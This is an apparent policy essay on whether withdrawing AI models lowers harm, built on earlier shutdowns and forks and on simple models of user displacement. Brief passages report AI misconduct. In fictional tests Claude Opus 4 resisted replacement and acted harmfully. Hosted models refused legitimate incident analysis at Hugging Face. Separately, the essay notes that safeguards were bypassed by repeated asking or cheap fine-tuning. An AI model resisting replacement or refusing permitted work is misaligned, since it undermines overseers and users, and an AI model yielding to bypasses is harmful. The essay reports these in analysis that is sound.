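Dark-web markets are shopping sites that people reach through Tor or similar software. They sell mostly drugs, usually for Bitcoin. The first successful one, Silk Road, opened in early 2011, and the FBI closed it in October 2013.

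ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 marketplace closures. Police shut some of the marketplaces, and the owners of others ran off with their customers' money. Total trade across all marketplaces returned to its previous level within nine days on average, and within about three days in half the cases. Trade was growing for most of the period studied, so even after it recovered, it may have been lower than it would have been without the closure.

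Small customers were the least likely to move to another market. The typical user who moved had traded $263 on the market that closed, compared with $74 for the typical user who did not. In the first week, one market took in an average of 66 percent of the users who moved, usually the market that already had the most trade. Buyers and sellers both have reason to choose the busiest market because it gives them the most people to trade with.

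Recovery took longer after November 2014, when police in 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) estimates sales on five large markets from customer reviews. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets that survived, and then climbed well past their old level. The nine weeks included Christmas, when trade slows anyway, and the researchers had only partial snapshots of each market.

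Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that only 8 percent of dealers who had sold exclusively on the closed markets were selling on either surviving market 12 weeks later. Among dealers who had already sold on both closed and surviving markets, 89 percent were still active. Ladegaard, in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, found far more movement. Of 672 sellers on Silk Road 2, 357 did business on Agora and 298 on Evolution, the two surviving markets. But that count included sellers who already had a second shop, so much of the apparent migration may have been sellers falling back on existing accounts.

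Ladegaard also studied the arrest of one large seller, which gives a rare estimate of how much of a gap competitors fill. HollandOnline was earning about $11,800 a week from selling MDMA on Agora when Dutch police arrested him in December 2014. Eighteen other Dutch sellers then increased their combined weekly revenue from about $33,200 to $40,200. The increase equaled about 59 percent of his revenue, which corresponds to a competition coefficient of roughly 0.6 in the Lotka-Volterra model. This calculation assumes that his arrest caused the whole increase, but trade in other drugs was also growing on Agora after Christmas.

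### Closures with more lasting effects

In July 2017 police closed one darknet market and tried to use its replacement to monitor the users who moved there. Dutch police had secretly taken over a market called Hansa, which they ran for 27 days. During that time the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without saying it was responsible. Hansa's trade more than doubled the following week, according to *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017). People who moved from AlphaBay to Hansa in those weeks were under far more oversight than before, because the police recorded logins and orders, switched off the encryption that protected private messages, and banned sales of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny doses.

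van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for lasting effects among the 220 sellers who joined another market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay alone, but only 2 percent came from Hansa alone. Around 40 percent had no traceable past. Some were probably beginners, and others may have abandoned their old names because police had been watching them. A seller who did that lost the customer ratings that brought in business. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, however, so it would have supplied fewer sellers even if police had never run it.

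Dittus found that total trade returned to its previous level less than a month after the operation. The number of markets recovered much more slowly. Ladegaard counted 26 before the closures, 17 afterwards, and still 17 almost 11 months later. Trade can evidently recover without new sites if the surviving ones can take more customers.

The strongest evidence of a lasting fall comes from Hydra, a Russian-language market that German and American authorities closed in April 2022. The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022* reports that revenue across all dark-web markets fell from $2.6 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2022. Revised estimates in *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users* put the fall at $3.1 billion to $1.5 billion. Hydra still earned more than any other market in 2022, despite operating for less than four months. Its size may have made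 it hard to replace, but three rivals were already competing for its users, and an annual total can't show how much of its business they had won by December.

A replacement can also fail under the added demand. When police closed Archetyp, a large European drug market, in June 2025, sellers contacted their customers within hours and many moved to a market called Abacus. Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that the influx caused outages at Abacus and that the market vanished within weeks, probably with its users' money. Sellers could move quickly because their digital signatures proved who they were on any site.

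### Whether closing Silk Road caused a radiation

Of all these cases, the aftermath of Silk Road's closure looks most like a burst of new forms. Soska and Christin write in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* that the closure "spawned" an entire ecosystem of markets. Silk Road had only one rival in its first months, whereas Ladegaard counted an average of 18 markets between 2014 and 2018. People opening new markets did not have to write their own software, because anyone could already download a free program for running one, according to Techdirt's *The Unintended Consequences Of The Shutdown Of Silk Road*.

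Even so, the new markets do not meet the definition of an adaptive radiation. Most copied Silk Road's design and competed for the same buyers, and trade kept concentrating on one or two of them. Demand was also growing quickly before the FBI shut Silk Road down, so more markets would probably have opened anyway.

Some successors had looser rules. Silk Road banned weapons and stolen bank-card data, but Evolution, where many of Silk Road 2's sellers later did business, allowed both. Other markets were stricter, and at least one banned fentanyl without police involvement. Ladegaard doubts that users would reject a market because it sold dangerous goods if they had few reliable alternatives. If so, the rules users end up with depend largely on which sites survive.

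### Forums that lost their host

Reddit's 2015 bans are among the best evidence that removal can work. The site closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and a large racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) identified words typical of hate speech on those two forums and compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

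The study covered only Reddit, so it could not measure what former members wrote after leaving the site. Some went to Voat, a similar site with fewer rules. Those who stayed on Reddit used forums with more oversight than the banned ones. They faced the same moderators as before and other users who would not tolerate the old language.

The outcome was worse when whole communities left together. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2020) examined two Reddit forums whose leaders set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The study compared activity just before and after each move and matched users' accounts between Reddit and the new sites. Both communities shrank and attracted fewer newcomers, but posts by people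 who moved from r/The_Donald became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation.

A smaller community can do more harm if its remaining members become extreme enough, and the study could not measure offline harm. The reduction in size may not last either. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) notes that websites founded after the r/Incels ban grew rapidly.

Vu and colleagues' own study concerns Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns. It had its own website, so no single company could delete it. In August 2022 a Canadian transgender activist whom members had targeted started a campaign to get the forum's suppliers to drop it. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks designed to overload it, stopped serving it on 3 September. Several other companies followed, and the forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another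 in October.

Searches for the forum Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold when Cloudflare blocked it. During the outages, members talked on the messaging service Telegram, then returned when the forum came back. Activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly, so there was no competitive release. By the end of the year, Kiwi Farms had roughly half its former daily posts and active users.

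The researchers also report that 87 percent of casual users and about half of core members left. These figures exaggerate the losses because they compare everyone who had posted between 2013 and the start of September 2022 with those who posted in the next four months, and many casual users must have stopped posting years earlier. The fall in daily activity is better evidence because it was measured from shortly before the disruption to shortly after it.

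New members posted about twice as much toxic language as usual in their first two weeks, but then became more like existing members. The change in who could influence the forum lasted longer. The forum moved to a hosting company its owner had founded, and he built his own protection against attacks. The companies that cut it off had used most of their leverage, and the campaign against it had faded within weeks.

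### Forks that companies fight and forks that they support

When a program's code is public, its users can maintain it themselves. Yuzu was a free program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on an ordinary computer. Nintendo sued its developers in February 2024, and a week later they agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop work. Other programmers soon published new versions based on Yuzu's code, including Suyu and Sudachi.

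Nintendo also pursued copies of Yuzu's code, and one copyright notice that spring led GitHub to remove more than 8,000 of them. In October the main developer of Ryujinx, a rival program that might have taken over Yuzu's users, stopped work after Nintendo contacted him. New forks of both programs still appeared. The number of copies on GitHub is a poor measure of use, since a programmer can make one with a single click and never change it. But the forks did reduce accountability, because many of the people maintaining Yuzu's forks used pseudonyms, whereas Nintendo had been able to sue the company behind the original.

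TrueCrypt was a popular disk encryption program whose developers were anonymous from the start. In May 2014 they announced that they were abandoning it, warned that it might have unfixed security problems, and recommended Microsoft's encryption instead. A French programmer, Mounir Idrassi, had released a fork called VeraCrypt almost a year earlier, and it became the main successor.

VeraCrypt had a publicly known developer, Idrassi, to whom users could report problems. When a Google researcher found two serious flaws in TrueCrypt in 2015, Idrassi fixed them in VeraCrypt, but nobody was left to fix TrueCrypt itself. Independent auditors examined VeraCrypt the following year and found eight critical flaws, some of them in features Idrassi had added, and he fixed most of them in the next version. Nobody could monitor or recall either program once people had downloaded it, so the improvement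 in oversight was that VeraCrypt had someone who could fix its flaws.

Redis and Terraform show how quickly a well-funded fork can appear. Redis is a database that websites use for information they need instantly, and Terraform is a tool for setting up cloud computing. Both remained available, but the companies behind them changed the licences for new versions to stop competitors from selling services based on them. Meta similarly kept the weights of Muse Spark private while its older models remained available.

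| | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Licence change | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Linux Foundation announces support | 20 September 2023 | 28 March 2024 |

OpenTofu and Valkey, the forks of Terraform and Redis, are managed by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs shared software projects. Under its rules, programmers from several companies make decisions about the forks in public, and no single company can change the licence alone. These rules make the forks' managers more accountable to users than the owners of Terraform and Redis had been, but they don't give the foundation power to monitor or limit how people use the software.

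The foundation's supporters had their own interests in backing Valkey. Amazon and Google sold Redis as a service and were among the companies the new licence was meant to restrict. Their self-interest helped users, because both companies needed a reliable program and could pay engineers to maintain it. They could also do so openly, since the old licence permitted forks. Anyone who continued Yuzu, however, risked a lawsuit, which discouraged organisations that might have supervised the work.

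### The features that separate the outcomes

The table compares the main cases. "Legal substitute" means a lawful way to get much the same thing at the time of the closure.

| Case | Public code | Legal substitute | Users needed one another | Enforcement continued | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | No, but rivals were available | Very limited | Yes, to supply songs | Yes | Use moved to networks without a central operator |
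| Megaupload | No | Yes | Partly, to upload films | Yes, against other sites | Legal digital film revenue rose 6.5–8.5% |
| Dark-web markets | Sometimes | No, for most goods | Yes | Yes, in bursts | Trade usually recovered within weeks |
| Reddit's 2015 bans | No | Yes, other forums | Yes | Yes, on Reddit | Much less hate speech from those who stayed |
| Kiwi Farms | No, but the owner had the data | Yes, for ordinary discussion | Yes | Only for a few months | Activity halved, under less outside control |
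| Yuzu | Yes | Yes, Nintendo's console | No | Yes | Forks with less accountable developers |
| TrueCrypt | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody was enforcing anything | A fork with a named maintainer |
| Redis and Terraform | Yes | Yes | Partly, to share the work | Nobody was enforcing anything | Forks run by a foundation |

An open-weight model resembles a program with public code, while a hosted model is more like Megaupload. Open-weight models are harder to maintain than programs, though, because a volunteer can repair one line of code, but correcting a model usually means retraining it and testing whether something else has changed. Developers who fork an AI model may therefore find it harder to match VeraCrypt's improvements on TrueCrypt.

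**A legal substitute.** As after some earlier shutdowns, people who lose an AI model they use for ordinary work such as coding can switch to a legal substitute, because several companies sell similar models. They are less likely to find one when the withdrawal is meant to stop the activity itself. Film studios could sell Megaupload's users the same films, but no company can lawfully offer sexual deepfakes of real people. Users may also reject a legal substitute because they are attached to a particular model, as some users of GPT-4o did.

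Some online services depend on users who need one another. Kiwi Farms lost value when its members scattered, and a drug market with few sellers is of little use to buyers. A model on a private computer works just as well if nobody else has it, so scattering its users does not weaken it. But scattering would weaken sites where people exchange models, such as Civitai, and groups of developers who work together to improve a model.

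Continued enforcement can keep a successor small or stop a rival from taking over, as Nintendo did with Ryujinx. It may still fail while demand is strong and sellers can move easily, as it did with the dark-web markets. Authorities can keep up the pressure on sites that host AI models and online services that run them, but rarely on people who run private copies.

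## When a withdrawal lowers total harm and when it raises it

A withdrawal can lower total harm even when it pushes some people towards models with less oversight, if enough others stop. The result depends on the size of each group and on how much more harm the less supervised use does.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that all use of a model does one unit of harm in total before the withdrawal. That use then splits into three shares, which add up to 1:

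- s is the share that stops.
- r is the share that moves to a rival with the same oversight and does as much harm as before.
- d is the share that moves to models with less oversight, where each use does k times as much harm.

Total harm afterwards is r + dk. Subtracting the original 1, which equals s + r + d, gives

change in harm = d(k − 1) − s

The withdrawal therefore lowers harm only if d(k − 1) is less than s. The break-even value of k is 1 + s/d, so it depends on how many people stop for each person who moves to a less supervised model.

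In an invented case, 10 percent of use stops, 85 percent moves to an equally supervised rival and 5 percent moves to less supervised models, where each unit of use does k times as much harm as before. Total harm is unchanged if k is 3 and falls by 5 percent if k is 2. If k is 5, the rival's users do 0.85 units of harm and the others do 0.25, so the total rises by 10 percent, even though 95 percent of the original use has either stopped or stayed under the same oversight. A competition coefficient from the Lotka–Volterra model would be 0.9 whether k is 2 or 5, because it measures how much activity returns, regardless of how harmful it is.

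Nobody has measured all four quantities for a real withdrawal. OpenRouter's traffic after the Fable suspension does not show how many people stopped and how many switched, and the studies of deepfake sites counted posts without measuring the harm each one did.

### Who moves, and what they move to

The calculation treats all users alike, but it should weight them by the harm they do, because people who misuse a model have more reason than others to look for one without safeguards. Suppose that misusers account for 2 percent of use and do all the harm. If 30 percent of them stop, 20 percent go to the supervised rival and 50 percent go to less supervised models, break-even falls from 3 to 1.6. A survey of ordinary customers would miss this difference, because the shares for all users could still be 10, 85 and 5 percent.

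*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is some evidence about what misusers choose, but it doesn't show that attackers moved to open models because another model was withdrawn. Some attackers also still use hosted models without permission, through the resellers.

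A substitute with less oversight does not always cause more harm per use, because it may be less capable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it less capable than the strongest models. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

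The American models' safeguards were off in these tests, so k depends on what share of attempts they normally block. A model that completes the network attack 60 percent of the time without safeguards would succeed 6 percent of the time if they blocked 90 percent of attempts. Kimi K3 succeeds 10 percent of the time, so k would be about 1.7. If the safeguards blocked only half, k would be one-third, and moving attackers to Kimi K3 would reduce harm. These blocking rates are invented, and a real attacker could try again after a refusal. Still, withdrawing a powerful model with weak safeguards is more likely to help than withdrawing an equally powerful one with strong safeguards.

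The supervised rival may also be safer or more dangerous than the original. If each use of it does j times the original harm, the change becomes r(j − 1) + d(k − 1) − s. Because most people in the example go to the rival, even a small difference in its harm shifts the break-even value of k substantially. That value rises to 4.7 if the rival is 10 percent less harmful than the original and falls to 1.3 if it is 10 percent more harmful.

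Finally, people who move may pay for new derivatives, which then attract users who never used the withdrawn model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that the success of open models in repetitive business tasks will bring more investment in specialised ones. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, a company that fine-tunes a fully open model improves its performance by (1 − c)/2, where c is the running cost and revenue is 1 for each unit of performance. If c is 0.1, the improvement is 0.45, and doubling the revenue per unit would raise it to 0.95. The paper does not study withdrawals, so the amount of revenue a withdrawal would bring is unknown.

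The table applies each change separately to the invented example.

| Assumption | Break-even k |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3.0 |
| Misusers do all the harm, and half of them move to less supervised models | 1.6 |
| The rival is 10% safer | 4.7 |
| The rival is 10% more harmful | 1.3 |
| New derivatives attract extra use equal to 2% of the original | 2.1 |

### How long each group waits for a substitute

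These calculations compare harm before and after people have moved, but finding a substitute takes time, and longer for some people than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines that difference with a model of a developer deciding how to release a new AI system. People who lose a hosted model also have to wait for a substitute.

Commey distinguishes capable adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, from casual misusers and from defenders, such as software maintainers. Commey assumes that, under restriction, capable adversaries and defenders get substitutes at constant yearly rates, so a group's chance of getting one next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The rate is 0.95 for capable adversaries, who might steal weights or train a replica, and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for capable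 adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

A discount rate, ρ, makes early access count for more than late access. If a group gets a substitute at time T, its access from then on is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives

A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

At a discount rate of ρ = 0.1, permanent access from the start is worth 10. The formula gives 0.95/(0.1 × 1.05), or about 9.05, for capable adversaries and 0.70/(0.1 × 0.80), or 8.75, for defenders, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders. Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, which gives about 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders.

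The table shows why this doesn't mean the developer should publish the weights. It uses ρ = 0.1 and assumes that casual misusers would never find a substitute themselves.

| Group | Access under restriction | Access after immediate release | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 9.05 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Defenders | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Casual misusers | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Defenders gain slightly more than capable adversaries, but casual misusers gain far more than either. Release is better only if the defenders' gain prevents more harm than the other two groups' gains cause, after allowing for other benefits and the fact that nobody can recall the weights. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but after a year release still adds more to adversaries' capability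 than to defenders' because the model is five times as useful to adversaries.

Commey compared four policies using 2,048 combinations of assumptions about these and other quantities. Each policy came out best in some of them:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
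| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. It was best about half as often when adversaries found substitutes quickly as when they found them slowly.

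Researchers lack real values for the main inputs. Commey lists six things they have yet to measure, including how long capable adversaries take to get a substitute and how much harm casual misusers would do. Commey's model still suggests that groups try harder to find a substitute when they value access more, so people would probably replace a dominant model sooner than an obscure one.

Commey also considers an adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Determined groups are in this position if they saved an open-weight model before a site deleted it. Further restriction does not make those groups less capable. It can still deter casual misusers, but it may also take the model away from law-abiding defenders. Controlled access is then worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

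After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on the company's own computers. This is one incident, and Commey notes that nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such work.

### Gomes's argument that restriction moves risk elsewhere

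Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models may make AI less safe. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Few countries can train or host advanced AI. Only 30 have public cloud sites with the necessary chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance.
2. Other countries therefore depend on open-weight models if they want to run and adapt AI themselves.
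3. If governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, people turn to unauthorised tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware.
4. These have less oversight than what people used before.
5. Restriction also leaves a technical weakness in place, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of hosted models as well as open-weight ones.

Gomes concludes that restriction alone may move risk instead of reducing it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that regulating complex systems predictably moves harm to less visible places. Gomes is more careful and accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in some cases, especially where a model has extreme capabilities.

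The weakest step in Gomes's argument is the claim about where people go after a model is withdrawn, because much of the evidence concerns chips and workplaces instead. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. That shows some buyers evaded a hardware ban, but not how many gave up. Someone who loses access to a hosted model can also switch to another one without smuggling anything.

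The workplace evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner. Leaders at 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. An organisation would count even if only one employee did so. If the tool was an ordinary hosted chatbot, the employer lost control over its use, but the provider could still monitor and limit it.

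Gomes also points to the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models. Most of that growth happened without any withdrawal, so it shows that alternatives exist, not that restrictions create them. All this evidence makes it likely that d is above zero, but Gomes's argument depends on how d compares with s, the share of use that stops, and none of the evidence measures that. The deepfake bans support Gomes better because activity grew on other sites, but those users had no lawful substitute.

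Gomes has firmer evidence for the step about fine-tuning, but that evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Gomes suggests. In the experiment Gomes cites, researchers removed a hosted OpenAI model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could still monitor such a model and close the customer's account, so some misuse of hosted models is possible, but the provider has a way to stop it.

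### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can argue that the extra time, cost or effort it imposes stops many casual misusers, even if it doesn't stop everyone. When dark-web markets closed, most users who did not move to another market had spent little. With AI, hardware is another barrier. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download it cannot run it themselves.

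Friction can change the result even if it affects few people. In the invented example, suppose half of those who would have moved to less supervised models give up instead. Then 12.5 percent of use stops and 2.5 percent moves to those models. The break-even value of k doubles from 3 to 6, and at k = 5 the withdrawal lowers harm by 2.5 percent instead of raising it by 10 percent.

Safeguards that experts can remove may still deter some casual misuse. Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of it and reduce the model's defensive value by 13 percent, but neither figure comes from measurements. In practice, safeguards can be very easy to bypass. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the institute's testers got past the refusals by asking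 a few more times, which takes no technical skill.

Restriction can also delay capable attackers long enough for defenders to prepare. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap may be longer in practice, since *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six on public tests, which developers can more easily prepare for.

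If substitutes are slow to arrive, a withdrawal can lower total harm for a while even if it later raises the rate of harm. Suppose that in the original example, with k = 5, less supervised substitutes take six months to arrive. Until then, the people who would use them have to stop, so harm is 15 percent lower. Afterwards it is 10 percent higher than before the withdrawal. That increase takes nine months to cancel the earlier reduction, so total harm stays lower for the first 15 months. If defenders use the first six months to fix weaknesses permanently, the benefit lasts longer.

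How much defenders can achieve depends on their speed. Commey gives the probability that a defender with early access installs protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public gets the model:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's rate of installing protection, λ is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the number of years before public release. AISI's gap of four to seven months can be used as an estimate of τ. With λ at 0.95 and an average installation time of about five months, the defender succeeds 50 to 63 percent of the time. If installation takes two years on average, the defender succeeds only 13 to 20 percent of the time.

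Some defenders are already working quickly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project maintaining the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand security flaws in a month. But users also have to receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Extra time therefore helps little if fixes are delayed while attackers can read them.

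How long a withdrawal delays attackers also depends on which other models they can already get. Removing the most capable hosted model might delay them for several months. Removing one that open-weight models have already matched would cause little or no delay, though it could still inconvenience them.

Restriction can also be reversed. A government that wrongly suspends a hosted model can restore it, as the United States did with Fable after 18 days, but nobody can recall published weights. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. This is a good reason to delay release when the danger is uncertain, until researchers know more.

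Controlled access can also cause lasting damage, for example if criminals compromise the provider or a government uses its control for political ends. In Commey's calculations, controlled access was the best option about half as often when such losses were large as when they were small. The argument about keeping options open is much stronger for withholding weights than for deleting them after release, because people already have copies by then. A site that deletes released weights has to justify doing so by the misuse it deters among people who have not yet downloaded the model.

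## How to withdraw a model without driving its users to less-overseen ones

Whoever withdraws a model can influence where its users go, and therefore whether total harm falls or rises. The table gives the probable effect of each choice, compared with cutting everyone off at once or, for hosting sites, deleting models only after complaints. The entries are inferences from earlier cases, since nobody has tested these choices separately.

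| Choice | Users who stop | Users who stay with or move to a supervised model | Users who move to an unsupervised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fallback on the same day | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Notice before a hosted model closes | Fewer | More | Probably fewer |
| Continued access for existing users | Fewer | More, mostly on the old model | Fewer |
| Preserving retired weights | No immediate change | No immediate change | No immediate change |
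| A narrower government order | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Published criteria for orders | Little immediate change | More over time | Fewer over time |
| Supervised access for legitimate users | Fewer | More | Fewer, except among people refused access |
| A ban on a harmful use | More, if authorities enforce it | Little change for lawful users | Some misusers |
| Shared removal lists | More | Little change | Fewer, mainly casual users |
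| Checks before publication | More | Little change | Fewer, mainly casual users |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Little change | Little change | Little change, but each can do less harm |

### Fallbacks, notice and retired weights

If a provider supplies a fallback, users who do nothing stay on a supervised model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same day, and OpenAI moved GPT-4o users' conversations to newer models by default. The main objection is that the fallback may not do the same job. Software written for one model often breaks with another, and many GPT-4o users did not want GPT-5. The fallback also must not have the flaw that prompted the withdrawal.

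Advance notice of a withdrawal, such as the 60 days Anthropic gives, allows customers time to test a replacement. It does not help anyone get a copy of a hosted model, although a rival could use the time to train a replica. If the model is dangerous, people who misuse it also keep access until the notice period ends.

Advance notice can backfire when a model is downloadable, because it gives people time to copy the files. Civitai's users archived the site's models of real people during the grace period it gave uploaders, and a few hours were enough for people to save WizardLM 2. A hosting site should therefore delete a dangerous file first and hear appeals afterwards, even though its mistakes would harm legitimate uploaders.

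A developer can also retire a model but leave it running for people who depend on it. Anthropic did a version of this with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. All paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app, and programmers can apply for API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. These users have little reason to look for an imitation. But the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Continued access also makes little sense if the developer is withdrawing the model because of its existing users or their attachment to it.

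Storing a retired model costs far less than running it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Stored weights don't help users on the day a model is retired, but they let the developer bring the model back if the replacement turns out to be worse or people start moving to imitations.

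Someone could steal a withdrawn model's weights if the developer preserves them. If the developer withdrew the model because it was extremely dangerous, destroying every copy might be safer.

Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them. One reason is that, in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and behaved harmfully when it had no other way to avoid replacement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic then published a page of advice on changing models. That advice is the part most likely to affect which model users move to, but its effect is unknown.

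### Narrower orders and clearer rules

A government order is narrow in practice only if the provider can apply it narrowly. The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, yet everyone lost access. The follow-up letter of 26 June was easier to apply. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos.

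The government could instead have ordered Anthropic to block the reported bypass of Fable's safeguards, as the company eventually did. Most customers would then have had no reason to leave. But a new filter takes time to build, and a government that thinks a model is helping attackers may not want to wait.

Customers also react to what a government might do next. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June directive had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Clear criteria would help customers judge which models are at risk, so fewer should leave supervised services as a precaution.

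The United States had published criteria before. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 close allies preferential access. Some allies objected to being in the middle tier, so clear rules can also cause resentment. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so we don't know whether it would have reassured customers.

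A threshold based on training can also miss dangerous derivatives. Gomes points out that European rules place most of their duties on developers who train large models or modify them significantly, but removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power.

Governments can keep a supervised route open for people with legitimate reasons to use a restricted model. The exemption for Mythos partners was a small example. Gomes suggests subsidising access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more users where someone can audit them, but not those who want to avoid supervision. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Organisations with little money and old computer systems are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, and a list of well-known institutions would probably leave them out. They might then turn to open-weight models for defence.

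### The EU ban on nudification apps

A government can also ban a harmful use and leave the underlying models available. On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. People who use image models for lawful work should have little reason to switch to less-overseen ones.

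The law firm Cooley explains that the ban applies to providers in two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make this material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification, and it lacks adequate safeguards.

A deployer, someone who uses a system that another party provides, breaks the rule only by using that system to make such material. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

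Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open in Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU's ban, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The one that appeared to have closed was subject to Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". She said this before authorities had had time to investigate and fine anyone, but the sites still open that day show that the threat of large fines had not persuaded most of the ten to leave in advance.

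Enforcement will also be hard because investigators cannot easily test the sites. Most sites seem to rely on asking users to confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But the law protects identifiable people, so the test does not prove that the sites would have broken the law. The journalists suggest giving testers legal protection to use real photographs donated for the purpose.

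To measure the ban's effect, researchers will have to compare the EU with other regions. The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. A year earlier, Indicator had counted just over 10 million worldwide for ten leading sites. The two lists of sites may differ, but if use is growing at a similar rate, European traffic could rise after the ban even if the ban is working. Researchers would also have to allow for Europeans who use VPNs.

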